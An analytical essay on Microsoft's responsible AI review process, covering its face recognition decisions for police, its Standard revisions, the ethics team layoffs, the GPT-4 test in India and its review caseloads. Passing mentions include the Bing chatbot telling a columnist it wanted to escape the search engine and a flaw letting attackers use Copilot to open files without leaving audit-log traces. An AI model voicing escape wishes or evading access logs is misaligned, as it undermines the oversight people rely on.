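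Relying on precedent saves reviewers from arguing the same question twice and makes them more likely to give two customers with the same request the same answer. But if reviewers approved a use because they were too optimistic about the technology, later teams could rely on that approval, and outsiders couldn't object because they can't read the precedents.

The first step, reporting, is probably the weakest. It is mandatory, as Microsoft stated in its 2023 report *Governing AI*, but a salesperson who reports a deal risks delaying or losing it. Looking for problems early in a project's design, as Microsoft advised other organisations to do, reduces this conflict somewhat, because a team has less to lose before it has promised anything to a customer.

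Between July 2019 and January 2021, Microsoft processed more than 200 of these reviews, or about 11 a month. Crampton reports a rise after March 2020, when more teams and customers wanted to use AI against Covid-19. This is unsurprising, since tools for triaging patients or tracing contacts can affect people's health and privacy. She doesn't say how large the rise was, or how many of the 200 ended in approval, conditions or refusal. The total, which had passed 600 by May 2023, is also hard to judge without knowing how many projects met the criteria but weren't reported.

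### The police request

In April 2019 Brad Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had recently turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras. According to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters story, Smith said that officers would have run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over" and compared it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than others, because the technology had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

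Smith also said Microsoft had declined to put face recognition on cameras covering the capital of a country that Freedom House, which rates political liberties, classed as not free. The company had agreed to supply it to an American prison, after concluding that the setting was limited and that the technology would make the prison safer. Microsoft wouldn't name the customers it had refused.

The training page describes a very similar case. An unnamed law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group considered each use separately. It decided that Microsoft would not support the use at traffic stops, which it called premature, because neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes.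 Microsoft explained this to the agency, which then dropped the idea.

The prison uses went ahead as a proof of concept. Microsoft required safeguards to keep people in control of the system, and a way for the agency and the company to exchange feedback. The agency also had to train its staff and come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

This is probably the same request that Smith described, but the accounts differ. He spoke of an agency and a prison as if they were separate customers, while in the training page one agency asked for everything. That agency could have been a county sheriff's office, which in California usually both patrols roads and runs a jail. But Newman's 2020 study of Aether mentions a federal prison, which a local agency wouldn't run, so Microsoft may have had more than one prison customer.

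Crampton's version is the shortest. She writes that a local California police department wanted real-time face recognition for patrols, that the review found this premature, and that Microsoft "turned down the deal". She says the case helped convince the company that society needed to debate face recognition and governments needed to pass laws on it. She doesn't mention a prison, but if the training page is about the same customer, Microsoft turned down part of a deal and accepted the rest.

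Omitting the prison decision makes the story simpler and more flattering, but that decision is more instructive than the refusal. Flat refusals are presumably rare, and the prison decision shows what reviewers did when they thought a risky use could go ahead with conditions. It is also easier to disagree with, because prisoners can't refuse to take part and Microsoft now advises customers to avoid face recognition where enrolment isn't optional.

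The dates also seem inconsistent. Crampton says Microsoft drew this red line as early as 2018, but in both the guide and the training page, the Champ worked on the case with the Office of Responsible AI, which didn't exist until 2019. It seems more likely that Microsoft described an old Aether case as if it had gone through the newer procedure, though the request may have taken many months to resolve, or a second agency may have asked for nearly the same thing later. The accounts also differ on who made the decision. The guide uses only "we", while the training page names the working group, which was supposed to only give advice.

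### The halt on sales to US police

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Smith announced a much broader restriction, promising not to sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Amazon had announced a one-year halt the day before, and IBM had said earlier that week that it would stop selling the technology. Smith added that Microsoft wasn't selling it to US police departments at the time, so the pledge affected only future sales.

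Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), welcomed the decision but said it came late. He asked Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that he said would legitimise and expand police use of face recognition. This objection is serious because the pledge ends when a suitable law passes and Microsoft lobbies on what such laws should contain, so a weak law could allow sales to police to resume.

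The pledge also didn't cover federal agencies. A week later the ACLU released emails, obtained through a lawsuit, showing that Microsoft had pitched face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) between September 2017 and December 2018. According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, the DEA tested the technology but had not bought it by November 2018, partly because the FBI had drawn criticism for its own use of face recognition. BuzzFeed News, which read the same emails, was less sure than the ACLU that Microsoft and the DEA had built a prototype.

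A Microsoft employee was still asking the DEA for a meeting in November 2018. Smith had publicly called for regulation four months earlier, and Microsoft drew its red line on patrols that same year. Neither the ACLU nor BuzzFeed News reports whether anyone sent the pitch to Aether for review. Selling face recognition to a drug enforcement agency seems to meet the third criterion fairly clearly, since Microsoft uses law enforcement as its example of a human rights risk.

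The ban on use by US police was still in force in 2026. Microsoft repeats the pledge in the documentation for Face API, its face recognition service for developers, and customers setting up the service must agree that it won't be used by or for a US police department. Microsoft applies the same rule to Video Indexer, a tool for analysing video. It also forbids police anywhere to identify people with real-time face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. Microsoft's answer to one agency in 2018 has become a written rule for every customer, which is good evidence for Crampton's claim that reviews sometimes lead to new red lines.

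The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* barred use by or for "a police department in the United States". Biometric Update described the rules that year as a complete ban for US police. In 2025, Microsoft replaced this code with a general one that refers to "a state or local police department". The new wording probably only clarifies what Microsoft already meant, but it makes it plainer that the ban doesn't cover federal agencies. Those agencies still have to apply for access, and the worldwide rule on patrol cameras also applies to them. Microsoft's approved uses for governments include identifying a suspect whom police have already caught, to help with the prosecution or defence.

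Smith's condition also appears to remain unmet. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, September 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit approval from Congress for federal biometric systems. Because the bill is aimed at federal systems, which Microsoft's ban doesn't cover, it might not settle the rules for local police even if it passed.

### Three lessons from the casework

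Crampton's first lesson is that different uses of the same technology have different risks, and that reviewers have to look at the details of each use. They need to ask whom a failure or misuse would hurt, and whether the technology is ready for that job.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that police scan 100,000 drivers a year and a system wrongly matches one innocent driver in 1,000 to a database of suspects. It will flag about 100 innocent people. If 50 of the drivers really are wanted and the system catches them all, two out of three alerts will still be false, and each false alert could lead an armed officer to detain the wrong person. The same error rate can be tolerable in a prison, where a guard who already knows the inmates can catch many of the errors.

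Daniel Kluttz, who runs the Sensitive Uses program, still works this way. In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz compared this approach with the regulation of genome editing. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, distinguishes a hazard, something that can go wrong, from a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is in a given application. US agencies therefore regulate the products that use genome editing instead of the technique itself. Kluttz said his team also concentrates on uses, and looks less closely at "a new spin on an old thing" than at something new. This is a sensible way to use limited time, though a familiar use can become more dangerous when the model behind it changes.

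The second lesson is that Microsoft has to test systems in real use as well as in the lab. A face recognition model can do well on clear, front-facing photographs but much worse on images of a driver at night. Crampton gives no example of a test that changed a decision, so it is hard to tell how much of this testing Microsoft did.

Her third lesson is that customers need to know a system's limits. Microsoft sells many of its AI services as components. With face recognition, for example, the customer decides where to put the camera and what happens after a match. The company began writing Transparency Notes, which explain what a system is for, what it can do and where it fails. Crampton describes them as filling the gap between marketing and technical documentation, and compares them with similar efforts elsewhere, such as Model Cards, which are short documents about a machine learning model.

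The Face API note was the first of these notices. Casework was one reason for it, and CCS Insight's March 2020 analyst report, *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI*, also links the notices to the skin-tone failures that Crampton had called instrumental.

Microsoft has since revised the note, and the 2026 version is useful in places. It explains, for example, that a confidence score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two faces match, a mistake customers could easily make. Microsoft also warns that it hasn't heavily tested the service on people under 18 or over 65, that lighting and weather affect results outdoors, and that customers should have a person or a second method as a backup when the system fails.

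But a note works only if customers read it and act on it. Apart from a few outright bans, most of this is advice to "avoid" or "carefully consider" a use, which leaves the decision to the customer. One definition in the 2026 version still contains the placeholder "[insert purpose]", which suggests that Microsoft didn't check every line closely. Application forms and vetting, which Microsoft now requires for face recognition, are a stronger control because they let the company refuse access beforehand.

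### How much one case can prove

In the police case, Microsoft refused a real customer for reasons that followed from its criteria, and it judged three uses of one technology separately. It later turned the refusal into a public rule. A review process that existed only for show would probably not have led to all of this.

The case is much weaker evidence about the process as a whole. Microsoft chose which case to publish, and it used the California refusal again in its 2023 report, according to Biometric Update. Because Microsoft hasn't named the agency, nobody can ask the agency whether it dropped the patrol plan willingly or how the prison trial went. If Crampton's date of 2018 is right, the decision came before the 200 reviews she counts, which start in July 2019, and her post gives no identifiable outcome from the period when her own office ran the process.

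The other decisions that Smith and Horvitz mentioned help a little, but they also come from Aether's early years and lack names. Companies have good reasons to keep customers' plans confidential, but Microsoft could have published totals without identifying anyone. These could have shown how many of the 200 cases its reviewers approved, approved with conditions or declined, and how often senior leaders overruled the reviewers.

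## What became of the program, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft finished the second version of the Standard in 2022. Within a year it was rushing to add OpenAI's language models to its products. Crampton's post had not dealt with language models.

### The second Standard

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft (2022) released the second Responsible AI Standard to the public, partly to invite feedback. According to Microsoft's reference guide to the standard, a core group of more than 30 people wrote it, including lawyers, designers, engineers and research scientists. It has the structure Crampton had previewed. TechInformed, a technology news site, gives the example of accountability, which Microsoft broke down into things a team can do, such as impact assessments, data governance and human oversight.

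On paper, the new version gave the pilot teams the concrete requirements and extra tools they had asked for. The privacy association IAPP reported that Crampton called it "actionable and concrete". *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Microsoft itself had found the first version vague, and that nearly 20 developer tools accompanied the second.

Fitting the Standard more closely to engineers' everyday work took longer. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal workflow tool, launched in 2024, that brings the Standard's requirements together in one place "to reduce unnecessary toil". The tool came about four years after the pilot, and the wording suggests that teams had found the process laborious. All of this is Microsoft's own account of its rules, and the engineers who complained about the first version are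 best placed to say whether the second solved the problem.

The Standard's clearest effect on products was in face analysis. To comply with it, Microsoft withdrew the features of its face recognition service that estimated a person's age, gender or emotional state from a picture. It stopped offering them to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year, until June 2023, to stop using them. New customers for face recognition and text-to-speech also had to apply for access. Microsoft removed features that customers were paying for, which is better evidence that the Standard constrained the company than anything in its wording. But some existing customers went on estimating people's emotions for months after Microsoft had decided that its service shouldn't offer this.

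The Standard also soon became dated. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Microsoft published the Standard, and in 2023 Microsoft wrote separate requirements for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. More guidance followed in 2024 and 2025, including on systems that remember past conversations and on agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

### The ethics and society team

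Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, separate from the three central bodies Crampton described. The team designed Judgment Call, the role-playing game that helps designers imagine how a product could do harm. In March 2023, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the team no longer existed.

The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft reduced it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, mostly by moving people to other parts of the company. On 6 March 2023 it told the rest on a video call that it was eliminating the team, as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts across Microsoft. Because most of the earlier reduction came from transfers, fewer than 30 people lost their jobs.

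Former employees told Platformer that the team had turned principles into product design. One said that colleagues would read what came out of the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. The pilot teams had said something similar about the first Standard. The former employee doesn't say when this happened, so it may have been before the second version, but the account suggests that teams needed better rules as well as people to interpret them.

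Microsoft replied that its overall investment in this work was growing, and that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting the principles into practice. This could well be true, and moving specialists into product teams fits the hub-and-spoke model. But the statement includes no figures, and someone who has responsible AI as one of several duties can't easily replace a person who worked only on that.

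The best evidence about the motive is a recording, obtained by Platformer, of a meeting after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that pressure from Nadella and from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said that much of the team would move elsewhere as a result, and when an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined. He also said that the team was "evolving" and would not go away, but it was gone within five months. Montgomery was explaining the decision on the company's behalf, so his account is better evidence of the motive than that of employees who lost their jobs, who may have reasons to be harsh about Microsoft.

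Platformer also describes a case in which the team's advice had limited effect at best. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts using OpenAI's DALL-E. Testers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other, probably weaker, changes.

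### GPT-4 in India

In February 2023 Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot soon told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had applied what it learned to the new Bing.

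That statement did not mention GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The Indian outlet Madhyamam, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without users' knowledge. According to this account, Microsoft did so against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board the two companies shared. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

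The joint body was the Deployment Safety Board. In a document on its safety policies, Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or later deployment. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models they reviewed. This is consistent with the New Yorker's account, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the trial in India but before its general release. Microsoft might also argue that a limited test isn't a release. But if members of the public were using the model in the trial, the reasons for reviewing it before release applied to the trial too.

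Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. After the New Yorker published its investigation, the company confirmed that they had, but the claim that Microsoft bypassed the board still depends on the magazine's reporting. One detail in Madhyamam's summary is puzzling, since Microsoft reportedly kept the test from OpenAI's leaders, yet someone at OpenAI must have known enough to advise against it.

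If the account is right, the episode is more damaging than the loss of the ethics and society team, which could only advise. Microsoft had presented the board as a check before release. The episode also affects how far outsiders can rely on the company's descriptions of its own process, because its first answer about the model was false. It is unclear whether the Office of Responsible AI reviewed the trial separately.

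### The Responsible AI Council, and what happened to Aether and RAISE

Microsoft now has a Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, which meets every quarter and provides oversight from the top of the company. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. According to Microsoft, each is accountable for whether their group follows the rules. Under each vice president, a division lead runs the day-to-day process with senior Champs. The program also reports regularly to a committee of Microsoft's board.

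This fixes a weakness in the 2021 design, in which a Champ could raise a problem but it was hard to tell which executive had to answer for it. But the accountable executive usually also wants the product to ship. Scott is the clearest example because he leads the Council and was one of the two people Montgomery had described as pressing for speed. Having powerful executives in charge probably gets the rules more attention than a separate ethics team could, but it doesn't make the Council independent of the business.

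The older bodies are harder to trace. Microsoft's 2025 report still lists Aether among the groups that help to find and manage risks, along with a group called "RAI engineering". While the Office of Responsible AI drafts a policy, RAI engineering builds the tools and writes the technical instructions for that policy. RAISE did this job in 2021, so RAI engineering is most likely the same group renamed, or its successor.

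Neither Aether nor RAISE appears in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in September. Microsoft hasn't announced that it closed them, and their absence from the report doesn't mean that it did. But other groups now do much of what Aether used to do. A Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from research, policy and engineering advises on complicated cases, much as Aether's working group did. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI also started an Emerging Technologies program to write early guidance on capabilities that formal policy doesn't yet cover. Aether had kept the work on new and unsettled problems when the office took over its other duties.

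### The rebuilt Standard

In the same report, Microsoft describes a "re-engineered" Responsible AI Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it, and the company checked the design against more than 100 laws and proposed laws. The new Standard has two chapters:

- The developer chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. It has separate requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build their own systems, and for finished applications.
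- The deployer chapter, which is new, covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own websites and products.

In the developer chapter, core requirements apply to everything of a given type, and scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. A chatbot that remembers its users between conversations, for example, would have to meet the core requirements for applications and also a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires the team to keep the chatbot from behaving too much like a person and to set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

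Microsoft says it made the split so that it can update the scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change, a reason it repeats in the launch post, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). This is sensible, because after 2022 the company had to keep adding guidance around a fixed document. The split also makes general-purpose language models easier to assess, a problem that Crampton's post left open, because a team can say whether its product has a memory, acts on a user's behalf or holds open-ended conversations, and those facts now determine which extra rules apply.

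Microsoft also focuses more on what happens after release. An agent's risks depend on which tools and data it can reach and what it does over many steps, so a single review before release is likely to miss some of them. To address this, the company gives each agent an identity, limits its permissions and monitors its actions.

The new Standard is harder for outsiders to judge than the 2022 version, whose requirements Microsoft published. In its 2026 report, Microsoft explains how the new rules fit together and gives some examples, but doesn't reproduce the rules themselves. Microsoft says the deployer chapter requires teams to record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead, but doesn't say how much remaining risk would be too much.

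### How many cases, and with what result

Before Microsoft releases a generative AI product or feature, the team behind it submits it to the company's responsible AI experts. The experts received more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. To keep up, Microsoft automated part of the process. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then directs them to the requirements for that level of risk. This is a reasonable way to save experts' time for difficult products, but it probably means many of the 2,500 cases got a fairly light check. It also depends on employees answering the questions correctly, and Microsoft says it has added quality controls.

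The Sensitive Uses review is the more demanding process, and here Microsoft has published enough totals to work out how the caseload grew. After the earlier totals of 200 and 600, Microsoft gave one of more than 1,900 in 2026, including over 450 in the latest year. Subtracting each total from the next gives these approximate rates:

| Period | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | 200 | 11 |
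| January 2021 to May 2023 | 400 | 14 |
| May 2023 to June 2025 | 850 | 33 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 450 | 38 |

The rate has more than tripled since Crampton's post, and most of the increase came after early 2023, when Microsoft was adding generative AI to its products. In 2024, generative AI systems accounted for 77% of the cases. Growth since then has been much slower, at least compared with that of ordinary release reviews.

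The figures aren't strictly comparable, however, because Crampton counted reviews that Microsoft had processed, while the later total counts submissions, some of which may never have needed a full review. In the 2026 report, Microsoft calls the same 450 cases both "reviews" and "submissions". A higher number could also mean that employees have become better at reporting sensitive projects, or that Microsoft has more such projects.

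The kind of case has also changed. The police request came from a customer, but in the latest year slightly under 30% of cases involved custom systems for particular customers. Most of the rest presumably concerned Microsoft's own products. It is probably harder to tell colleagues not to launch a product the company has already invested in than to turn down one sale. More than 30% of all cases involved agents or similar systems, such as Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and manage a calendar.

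Microsoft doesn't say in its 2026 report how many of the 450 cases or 2,500 release reviews ended in refusal, delay or a changed product. Crampton didn't give such figures in her 2021 post either. Every product in the report's case studies got at least a limited release. Microsoft says its rules prohibit some uses outright, but doesn't say how often teams proposed them.

The case studies show that reviewers can impose conditions that Aether could only have recommended. According to the 2025 report, a Sensitive Uses review ends in requirements that often go beyond the Standard. Smart Impression, for example, drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, its team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being added to a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them.

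Microsoft also now reports some measured results, which Crampton's post lacked. Testers found that Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, guessed sensitive attributes such as personality or country of origin from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do so reduced this to 0.4%, but the instruction only accompanies the model, so a developer who leaves it out would presumably get a rate closer to 27%. Someone outside the company could try to reproduce these results because Microsoft released the model openly.

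Other results are too vague to check. Microsoft reports that Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks in tests, but it gives no rate and doesn't say what it compared the product with. The report gives more detail about a flaw that outside researchers found after release. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log that customers use to see who has accessed what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million other security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.
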